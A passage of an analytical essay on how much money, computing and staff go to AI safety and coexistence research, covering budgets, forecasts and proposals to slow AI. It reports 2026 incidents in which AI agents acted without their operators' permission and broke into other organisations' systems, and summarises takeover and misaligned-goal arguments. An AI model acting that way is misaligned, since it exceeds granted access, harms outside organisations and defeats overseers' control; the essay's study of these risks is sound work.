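This ratio doesn't measure the share of AI research that concerns safety, because capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years and mostly serve customers, including those using ordinary cloud computing. The ratio also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which do some of their work on those same chips.

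Research budgets are a better comparison. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports the Financial Times's figure of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2025, which matches Zitron's. The philanthropic grants that year equal 2.9 per cent of that amount.

A comparison for 2026 takes more guesswork. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, or about $12 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's research budget for 2026 is not public, but CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) suggests that its spending has risen steeply. If OpenAI's research budget doubled to $38 billion, the two companies together would spend about $50 billion.

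| Philanthropic grants | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion (2026) | Worldwide AI spending, $2.52 trillion | 0.07% |
| $1.8 billion (2026) | Capital spending by four companies, $725 billion | 0.25% |
| $0.55 billion (2025) | OpenAI's research and development, $19.2 billion | 2.9% |
| $1.8 billion (2026) | Research spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps $50 billion | 3.6% |

The last two ratios would be smaller if they included Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, and larger if they included the companies' own safety work. If OpenAI and Anthropic spent 4 per cent of that $50 billion on safety, the total would be $2 billion, more than all the philanthropic grants expected in 2026. At 1 per cent, it would be $500 million.

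Trends depend less on these choices, as long as the same things count each year. Philanthropic grants for safety should roughly triple between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's research budget grew about two and a half times between 2024, when it was $7.81 billion, and 2025. Anthropic's computing for research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Philanthropic money for safety is therefore not clearly growing faster than these companies' research spending.

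### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and funds research on making them safe. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, which suggests that the £240 million has to last several years. Its American equivalent receives $10 million a year. At recent exchange rates, the two agencies together spend about $100 million a year, which would add only 5 or 6 per cent to the philanthropic total for 2026.

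The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million and later grew to about £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new contributors. Schmidt Sciences is also a partner, so this money can't simply be added to the philanthropic total either. The project may matter more to academics than a cash-only fund of the same size, since some of its partners can offer computing as well.

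The US government spends far more on AI in general than on the agency that tests advanced models, which receives $10 million. Denford and colleagues searched federal contracts for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found that agencies had committed $7.2 billion under contracts dating from September 2023 to March 2026, or about $2.8 billion a year. The search would have missed safety research that the government funds through grants to universities, and some of the contracts may pay for testing. But the Defense Department accounts for nearly 99 per cent of the contracts' potential value, so civilian agencies that might study AI's effects on benefits, schools or courts buy very little by comparison.

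### What laboratories promise and disclose

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that the team never received close to the promised amount and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

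Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised computing would have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the promise covered only computing it had already secured. If a company promises 20 of its 100 units of computing and its capacity then triples every year, those 20 units fall from 20 per cent of its capacity to 7 per cent after one year, 2 per cent after two and less than 1 per cent after three. OpenAI says its capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

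In May 2024, Hinton, Bengio and 23 co-authors called in *Science* for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 would have been $6.4 billion, nearly twelve times what philanthropists gave the whole field that year. A company could get much closer to a third by relabelling existing work as safety research, such as making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, which customers want anyway. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* also concludes that society should spend much more. It uses work by the economist Chad Jones, who has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic.

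Outsiders can't check how far any company is from such a target. The OpenAI accounts that Zitron describes combine all research and development spending in one line. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret without a definition of safety research, because one experiment can improve both safety and capability. A useful disclosure would give the total budget, list the projects the company counted as safety, and let an auditor inspect a random sample of them.

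A company that accepted a minimum share for safety research would also have to decide whether to take the computing from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing among all three during a period of very fast progress. Taking computing from customers makes the service worse now but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but also exposes people to the risks of each level for longer.

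If customers will be much better off once the period of fast progress ends, delay does them a lot of harm, so the computing for safety research should come from them first. If they will gain less, capability research should give up some too. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, taking computing from customers and using most of it early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Those reductions depend on how quickly safety research lowers risk, which nobody knows. Gan's finding about timing may be more useful. Under the rules he tested, committing to a fixed share of computing before knowing how well safety research works does little harm, unless that research also speeds up capability.

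Anthropic's accounts show why a company might hesitate to divert a tenth of its computing to this research. A tenth of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 was about $900 million. Taking all of that from customers would have cut the computing that served them by 38 per cent, and if revenue had fallen in proportion, the company would have lost about $6 billion. Taking it from training, research and internal use would have cut those by at most 15 per cent. The company would have lost no revenue immediately, but it might have fallen behind its competitors.

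### A larger share of papers than of money

Counting papers makes safety look much better funded. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), using their titles and abstracts. It labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

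A language model can misjudge a paper from its abstract, and the boundary between safety and ordinary reliability is vague. The conference data also omit a good deal of safety research that appears only as preprints, reports or blog posts. These problems make the exact share uncertain but are unlikely to explain a 25-fold rise.

Safety's share of papers can be much higher than its share of money because a paper counts the same whatever it cost. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers at $200,000 each, and eight are about safety. Safety then has 8 per cent of both the papers and the money. If a company also spends $500 million training a model and publishes nothing about it, safety still has 8 per cent of the papers but only 0.3 per cent of the money. Real laboratories spend heavily in this way. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, which Zitron believes was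 mostly the cost of training models.

Much of the growth in papers also came from researchers who aren't counted in the philanthropic figures. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Universities or employers presumably paid for most of the others, so total spending on safety is higher than the grant figures.

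The papers are spread very unevenly across the problems of living with more capable systems.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Attacks on models and resistance to them | 584 | 25% |
| Training models to have the intended aims | 457 | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
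| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control of untrusted models | 9 | 0.4% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Scalable oversight makes up 0.3 per cent of all papers at these conferences. Research in other areas can help with it. For example, a better understanding of a model's internal workings might reveal when it is deceiving its overseers. But much of the work on attacks concerns getting chatbots to say forbidden things, which is a problem for companies today and may have little relevance to systems that outperform their overseers. The table captures less of the research on governance, because political scientists and lawyers rarely submit papers to machine-learning conferences.

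### Institutions and human roles

Nobody has counted the money or people devoted to research on keeping institutions accountable or finding roles for humans, partly because there is no agreement on what the subject includes. A labour economist who studies how AI affects junior lawyers may be doing coexistence research without calling it that, and a university may pay for the work out of its ordinary budget.

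Anthropic has promised $200 million for work with governments on how AI changes economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Even if the company spent it all in one year, it would equal only a ninth of the philanthropic total for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation also lists economic impact among its causes. Longview has a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic Ventures supports work on AI welfare and on cooperation between advanced AI systems. These subjects have more to do with bargaining with AI systems and what people might owe them than with schools, courts or jobs.

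Researchers could get a rough total by classifying existing grants. A breakdown of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money gives a range to account for organisations that do several kinds of work. The minimum, $28.2 million, counts only organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI, and the maximum, $30.6 million, includes those that did some AI work. The same method would probably give a much wider range for research on institutions and human roles, because many of the relevant people work in economics, law and political science. A wide range would still be useful, because if even the maximum were $100 million, a new funder with $50 million could change the field considerably.

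### Whether people, computing or money is the limit

Until recently, a shortage of money was the obvious explanation for how little research there was, but that may soon change. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

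Most of this money is not available yet, and much of it will go to other causes. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and OpenAI has postponed its own listing. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, in Spear's, repeats an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the AI boom could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. But it quotes an adviser to philanthropists who has seen no hard evidence of billions going to big problems. Global health and animal welfare are also popular with these donors. Still, if 5 per cent of the lower estimate went to AI safety, the $1.85 billion would double the philanthropic total for 2026.

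Funders may struggle to spend that much well. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, so to give $1 billion in a year, each would have to place about $14 million. Longview's 13 people would have to place about $27 million each, and the OpenAI Foundation's two $125 million each. Funders can give money away that quickly by making very large grants to well-known organisations, but small groups with new ideas take just as long to assess and receive much less. Research on institutions could suffer most, since it has few organisations large enough to absorb such grants.

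The supply of researchers also grows slowly. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical problems. His estimate came from counting organisations and probably missed many academics. The $1.8 billion expected in 2026 would come to about $1.6 million for each of the 1,100, far more than generous salaries and ordinary expenses require. FAR.AI, with over $30 million committed, planned to take a year to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. It also planned to train at least 20 fellows a year, but training them takes time from experienced researchers, who are already scarce.

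In six months, Anthropic spent more than three times as much on computing for training, research and internal use as philanthropists expect to give the entire field in 2026. Outside researchers therefore cannot afford to repeat experiments at the scale of the leading laboratories, and usually work on smaller models. This limits their findings, because methods that work on small models may fail on large ones, as Wen and colleagues found. More money alone would not solve this, because companies own the most capable models and decide who may study them and how closely.

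AI agents could partly make up for the shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues' agents cost $18,000, so $100 million would pay for more than 5,000 such projects, but the funder would soon need many more people who can tell which results to trust. Computing power is probably the tighter limit on problems where a program can score the results. Work on questions such as how a legislature should oversee an AI system it depends on is more likely to be limited by a shortage of people who understand both legislatures and AI, and an extra million dollars might do the most good if spent on training them.

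This funding may not last, because most of it depends on how well the AI industry does. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading laboratories are to lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter passed on an AI system's estimate of 10 per cent and thought the true figure might be higher. A fall of that size would reduce the Anthropic founders' $112 billion pledge to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also heavily invested in AI.

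A crash in AI shares might do limited damage to the research, because it would probably also slow capability work and give researchers more time. But relying on donors who hold those shares creates a conflict of interest even without a crash. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). If donors' wealth is mostly in AI shares, an investigator's most damaging findings could reduce how much those donors can give. Donors could avoid some of these problems by selling shares early and funding several years of work in advance, so that organisations don't have to dismiss researchers soon after training them.

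## The case for giving this research priority

Donors and governments could spend the same money on vaccines, clean energy or schools. The argument for putting more of it into coexistence research has five premises:

1. AI systems far more capable than people may arrive within years.
2. Things will not go well by default.
3. Some failures would be permanent.
4. Markets pay for too little of this research, because everyone shares its benefits.
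5. More effort now would improve the outcome.

Coexistence would also fail if people survived but permanently lost their say over the future, so the case for this research does not depend on expecting extinction. Extinction was the concern in 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling the reduction of that risk "a global priority".

If each of the five premises independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. That can be enough to justify funding the research, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. But a donor who doubts several of the premises can reasonably give to something else.

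### How soon such systems might arrive

Several well-known AI forecasts moved earlier in November 2026, mostly because of one investigation. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of this 90 per cent increase, so AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate.

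The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecasts, which mainly concern when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. By its definition, this happens when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think this is likely to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their simpler projections range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

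Others read the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi writes that the forecast goes somewhat too far. He also describes the more alarming view of Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and co-wrote the original debate proposal.

| Forecaster | Forecast or target |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
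| Lifland and colleagues, in November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, and a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Zvi | Somewhat less than an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace |
| OpenAI | Aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028 |

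Christiano's view is unusual. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear a takeover still expect the danger in a few years, not a few months.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind these changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers found most informative. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI studied its own models with a similar measure and found only a small increase in their rate of progress. The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by scaling its training runs faster, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

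Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites Imas and Garicano and adds evidence from work inside AI companies. At Google, AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after Naam adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week would require a little over seven doublings, which would take about two and a half years if the length doubled every four months and about seven years if it doubled every year. Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts predicted.

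Both sets of results could be right, because researchers can split a project into many short tasks, hand those to AI and still do the difficult parts themselves. METR's findings hint at this. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Unless the employees overestimated their productivity gain, much of it apparently didn't speed up the models' improvement.

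The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts often. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date earlier, shifting Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but revisions this large are a reason not to plan around a single year. The premise requires only a substantial chance that AI systems more capable than humans will arrive within years, and even someone who trusts Naam's data more than METR's would have trouble ruling that out.

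### Whether things would go well by default

During 2026, AI agents at several companies did things their operators had not permitted, and some broke into other organisations' systems. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that LeCun has argued the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The 400 scientists who called for an international containment body partly agree. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, their letter describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

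If LeCun is right, the premise still holds in a weaker form, because a good outcome that depends on a company improving its engineering does not happen by default. But his explanation affects what to fund. Security engineers already know how to isolate a computer from the internet, so a company that fails to do it needs inspection more than research funding.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, rejects Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades. He called it "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Constantin reports that Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Huang is right that nobody can derive such a number from data, since the event has never happened, but without data he can't show that the risk is small either. In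 the same interview, Huang said that laboratories should not ship AI they don't control. They can meet that condition only if someone knows how to establish control.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a fuller account of why the default might be tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods improve faster than they are turned into products, and that organisations adopt those products more slowly still. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time for audits, regulation and ordinary correction. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and expect people to limit what even a very capable system can do.

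This argument is persuasive for hospitals and power stations, but less so for AI companies, which use new models before anyone else does and where several of the 2026 incidents began. Some customers also adopt AI quickly. Engineers at the software company let about a third of code changes through without human review. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more research on how people use and misuse AI, so their view supports spending the money differently, not spending less.

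People can also expect AI to turn out badly by default without fearing that it will escape human control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence. Under the dominance doctrine, they keep control of it, and the first state or company to build it can disarm everyone else. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the existing order, although it may concentrate wealth and make mass manipulation easier. Which doctrine a donor accepts affects what to fund, since a better method for aligning superintelligence would do little to restrain the state that owned it.

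### Mistakes that nobody could undo

Engineers usually make a technology safe by correcting its failures, as when manufacturers change a plane's design after investigators study a crash. Hinton objects to treating AI this way because "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance". Companies can correct some AI failures, such as bias in a benefits system, but other mistakes less dramatic than a takeover may also be permanent. For example, a company can't recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied its weights.

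Faster technological progress would make mistakes harder to correct, because the people making decisions would not speed up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and illustrates this by imagining past events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

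Some of those who doubt this premise expect minor failures to come first and serve as warnings. The 2026 incidents did lead companies and scientists to ask for stricter controls. But a warning is useful only if the later failure resembles the earlier one and leaves time to act. Gradual disempowerment may produce no event as easy to notice as agents attacking a company.

Hinton has also compared AI to a bus, telling the Guardian that nobody would board one with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. However, some people may need medical treatments that AI could help develop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. For people like him, the harm from a delay is irreversible too. The analogy therefore doesn't settle whether to stop developing AI. It does support funding research into whether AI is safe, which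 costs very little compared with the harm that either an AI disaster or a needless delay would cause.

### Who would pay for shared benefits

Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to develop and would prevent $2 billion of expected damage worldwide. A developer that would bear 3 per cent of that damage would save only $60 million, so it won't fund the work, even though the world would gain twenty times the cost. Competitors could also use the method for free once the developer published it.

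Firms do gain from reliable products. A coding agent that never deletes a customer's files sells better than one that sometimes does, so no donor needs to pay for that improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extends the argument to recruiting. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

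Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see and care about. It is weaker for research that takes years to produce results or mainly protects strangers. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, for example, and could have done so whether or not it was a customer. Amodei also acknowledges that the race works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

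Liability could bring private and public interests closer together. If courts made the developer in the example pay for half of all the damage, the method would save the developer $1 billion, and it would develop the method without a grant. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, so liability gives it no added reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Liability also works only if there are still courts to enforce it after the damage occurs.

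Donors and governments may fund research that the market doesn't, so market failure alone doesn't show that the research lacks money. Technical safety research is much less neglected than it was, with philanthropic funding set to roughly triple in 2026. The case for priority is stronger for research on subjects such as appeals against automated decisions, which few safety funders pay for and no company can easily sell.

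### What more money and an earlier start would buy

Research usually has diminishing returns, because people tend to do the easiest and most promising work first. A common way to model this is to assume that value grows with the logarithm of spending:

value = *k* × ln(*S*),

where *S* is total spending and *k* reflects how important the problem is and how readily it yields to effort. Every doubling then adds the same amount, about 0.69 × *k*. Going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, at a hundredth of the cost. An extra dollar adds *k*/*S*, so it does most where spending is lowest. With equal *k*, an extra $10 million would add about 70 times as much value in a $10 million field as in a $1 billion field.

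This argument is weak because it assumes that *k* is equal. A field may be small because nobody has found a way to make progress in it, and if its *k* were 70 times lower, the advantage would disappear. The formula is also unreliable for very small fields, where the first few researchers may achieve little until there are enough to criticise one another's work. Nobody has measured *k* for any part of coexistence research. Low spending is therefore a good reason to look closely at a subject, but funders still have to judge whether anyone has a workable plan.

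Money also can't replace time. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a research programme that would need 8 years with its present staff. Three of those years consist of steps that must follow one another, such as running a trial, studying the results and only then designing the next trial. People can divide the remaining five years of work among themselves. With *n* times the staff, the programme takes

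3 + 5/*n* years.

Suppose a research project would take its current staff 8 years, and 3 of those years are work that extra people can't speed up. Five times the staff would cut the total to 4 years. Fifty times the staff would cut it to 3.1, and no number of people would bring it below 3. Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which describes how much extra processors can speed up a calculation.

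If society needs the result in 6 years, each year of hesitation raises the price:

| Years of waiting before the programme starts | Years left | Staff needed, as a multiple of the present number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | No number is enough |

Nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, but suppose they are equally likely to arrive in 2, 5, 10 or 20 years. With its present staff, the programme finishes before they arrive in two of the four cases. With five times the staff, it finishes in time in three. If funders wait two years to provide the extra staff, the number falls back to two, so the delay cancels the benefit of hiring them.

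In the two-year case, the programme fails regardless of funding. Someone confident in the shortest forecasts should therefore fund quick work, such as testing existing safeguards, or try to gain more time. Long programmes make more sense for someone who expects these systems in the 2030s. Shorter forecasts do not strengthen the case for every kind of safety research, although people usually assume they do.

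### Reasons to wait or to spend the money elsewhere

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight for alignment research. He says that slowing down in 2023 to study the models of the time would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. The usefulness of current models weakens one argument for waiting, which is that nobody can study a system that doesn't exist.

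If researchers will learn three times as much from a year's work on future models as from a year's work now, it makes sense to save some money for later. But later work may depend on earlier ideas. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, which gave other researchers years to look for faults in the method before they had models that could debate well. Research on institutions requires even less foresight, because researchers can learn how officials treat a computer's recommendations by studying current officials.

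AI systems already beat people at some alignment tasks with clear scores, and a related hope is that they will soon do the research themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people still can't leave everything to them, because some problems will arrive before any trustworthy superintelligence does, and because some solutions have to come first. For example, an agreement to share power has to be made while nobody knows which company or country will lead, because each then has a reason to accept limits on the eventual winner. The winner would no longer have that reason, even if an AI drafted an excellent agreement.

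In the lead-time model, AI systems that do research would shorten the work that people can divide and perhaps some of the work that they can't. They might finish a three-year sequence of computer experiments in a month, but they couldn't speed up a three-year study of how junior lawyers develop their judgment. Funders who expect rapid automation should therefore start the slow human studies now and leave more of the computing-heavy work for later.

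Safety research can also speed up progress in AI capabilities. Rewarding models for answers people prefer made them easier to direct, but it also made ChatGPT possible. Companies limit what they disclose partly because of the same worry. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying the details risked giving "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that protecting Anthropic's business was also a motive. The objection is strongest against methods that make a model more useful as well as safer. It hardly applies to research on courts, pensions or proof of personhood, so it is more a reason to change the mix of research than to reduce the total.

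AI also harms people today. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, argues that promises of superintelligence draw money and talent away from climate monitoring, education and public services, and that the damage will remain if the system never appears. He mainly criticizes investment in building superintelligence, which is hundreds of times larger than philanthropic spending on safety. A donor who accepts his argument might even want more research into whether the promises are true.

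Still, money spent on the theory of debate can't also help someone who has wrongly lost a disability benefit. Funders can avoid part of this conflict by choosing work that helps people now and later, such as auditing automated decisions. Where the conflict remains, the choice depends on how likely the donor thinks the later harms are and whether the money would reduce them. One advantage of helping people now is that they can tell the donor whether the help worked.

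### The case for not building them

Some critics agree that these systems are dangerous but oppose this research. They argue that if nobody can make the systems safe, studying how to live with them may only encourage people to build them.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that full control of a superintelligence is impossible. He has illustrated the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway. Another pulls over at the first safe place. A third guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next one, and a fourth decides that the passenger needs exercise and drives to a gym. As the car relies more on its own judgment, foolish orders can do less harm, but the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy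 concludes that no point on this scale offers both complete safety and complete control.

That seems right, but coexistence doesn't require complete control, just as a taxi passenger doesn't control every movement of the car. Yampolskiy also draws on results in computer science showing that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. Engineers get around this by writing programs they can check and refusing to use the rest. But nobody knows how to write a very capable AI system that can be checked this way, or how to check a large neural network so thoroughly after training it. The impossibility results don't prove that safe superintelligence is impossible, but Yampolskiy has good reason to ask the people who want to build it to show that they can control it.

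Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, make a narrower claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, for roughly these reasons:

1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right.
2. Many different goals produce the right behaviour in training and come apart later. Evolution shaped people to seek food rich in energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain none.
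3. A superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong goals would have reasons to remove people from its way and would be able to do it.
4. Developers can test a method only on systems too weak to take over. The first real test comes when failure is already permanent.

Each step has some support, but not enough to justify the confidence of the book's title. Training does shape behaviour beyond the examples it uses, and researchers have reduced several known faults in ways that carried over to larger models. But Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can safely test whether such results would hold for a system that could win a fight with its developers. A critic can hope that aims will drift only a little, or that weaker AI systems will catch the drift, but neither hope would meet the safety standards for a nuclear power station.

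Their claim concerns present methods, so there is still reason to look for better ones before anyone builds such a system. If Yampolskiy is right, there may be none to find, and the most valuable result would be evidence strong enough to persuade governments of that. In either case, stopping development is compatible with continuing research in principle, but the two compete in politics because a company can cite its safety team as a reason to be left alone.

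### Four proposals for using the time

Public proposals to ban, slow or contain advanced AI differ in how long they would last and in what they expect researchers to achieve.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What research would do with the time |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Establish whether anyone can build it safely, to the satisfaction of most scientists |
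| AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, 2026 | A verified deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 | Solve alignment, and find ways to spread power and keep decisions reversible |
| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Slower progress without a halt, with outside evaluators inside companies | Study current models, look inside them and test them for longer |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | An international body to set containment standards and record incidents | Set and improve the standards, partly by learning from incidents |

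The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised the superintelligence statement, which more than 1,500 people had signed when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It doesn't explain how scientists would reach that agreement without building the system. They would presumably need a theory that makes correct predictions about weaker systems. Developing one would be demanding, and the statement includes no plan or funding for that work.

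The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Instead, several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly, sharing "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it to Axios' *First look*. Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. So even this delay would leave economists and governments only a few years to work out how people would live without wages.

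Amodei would settle for much less time. He believes that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to work on alignment, interpretability, testing and better day-to-day operations. In November he suggested a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

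In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by only about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates come from the group's model, which did not predict the acceleration METR found, so they may be far off. If they are roughly right, the law would add little time for a research programme whose steps must be done in order and take three years. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international deal. He wants companies to pause first and negotiate during the pause.

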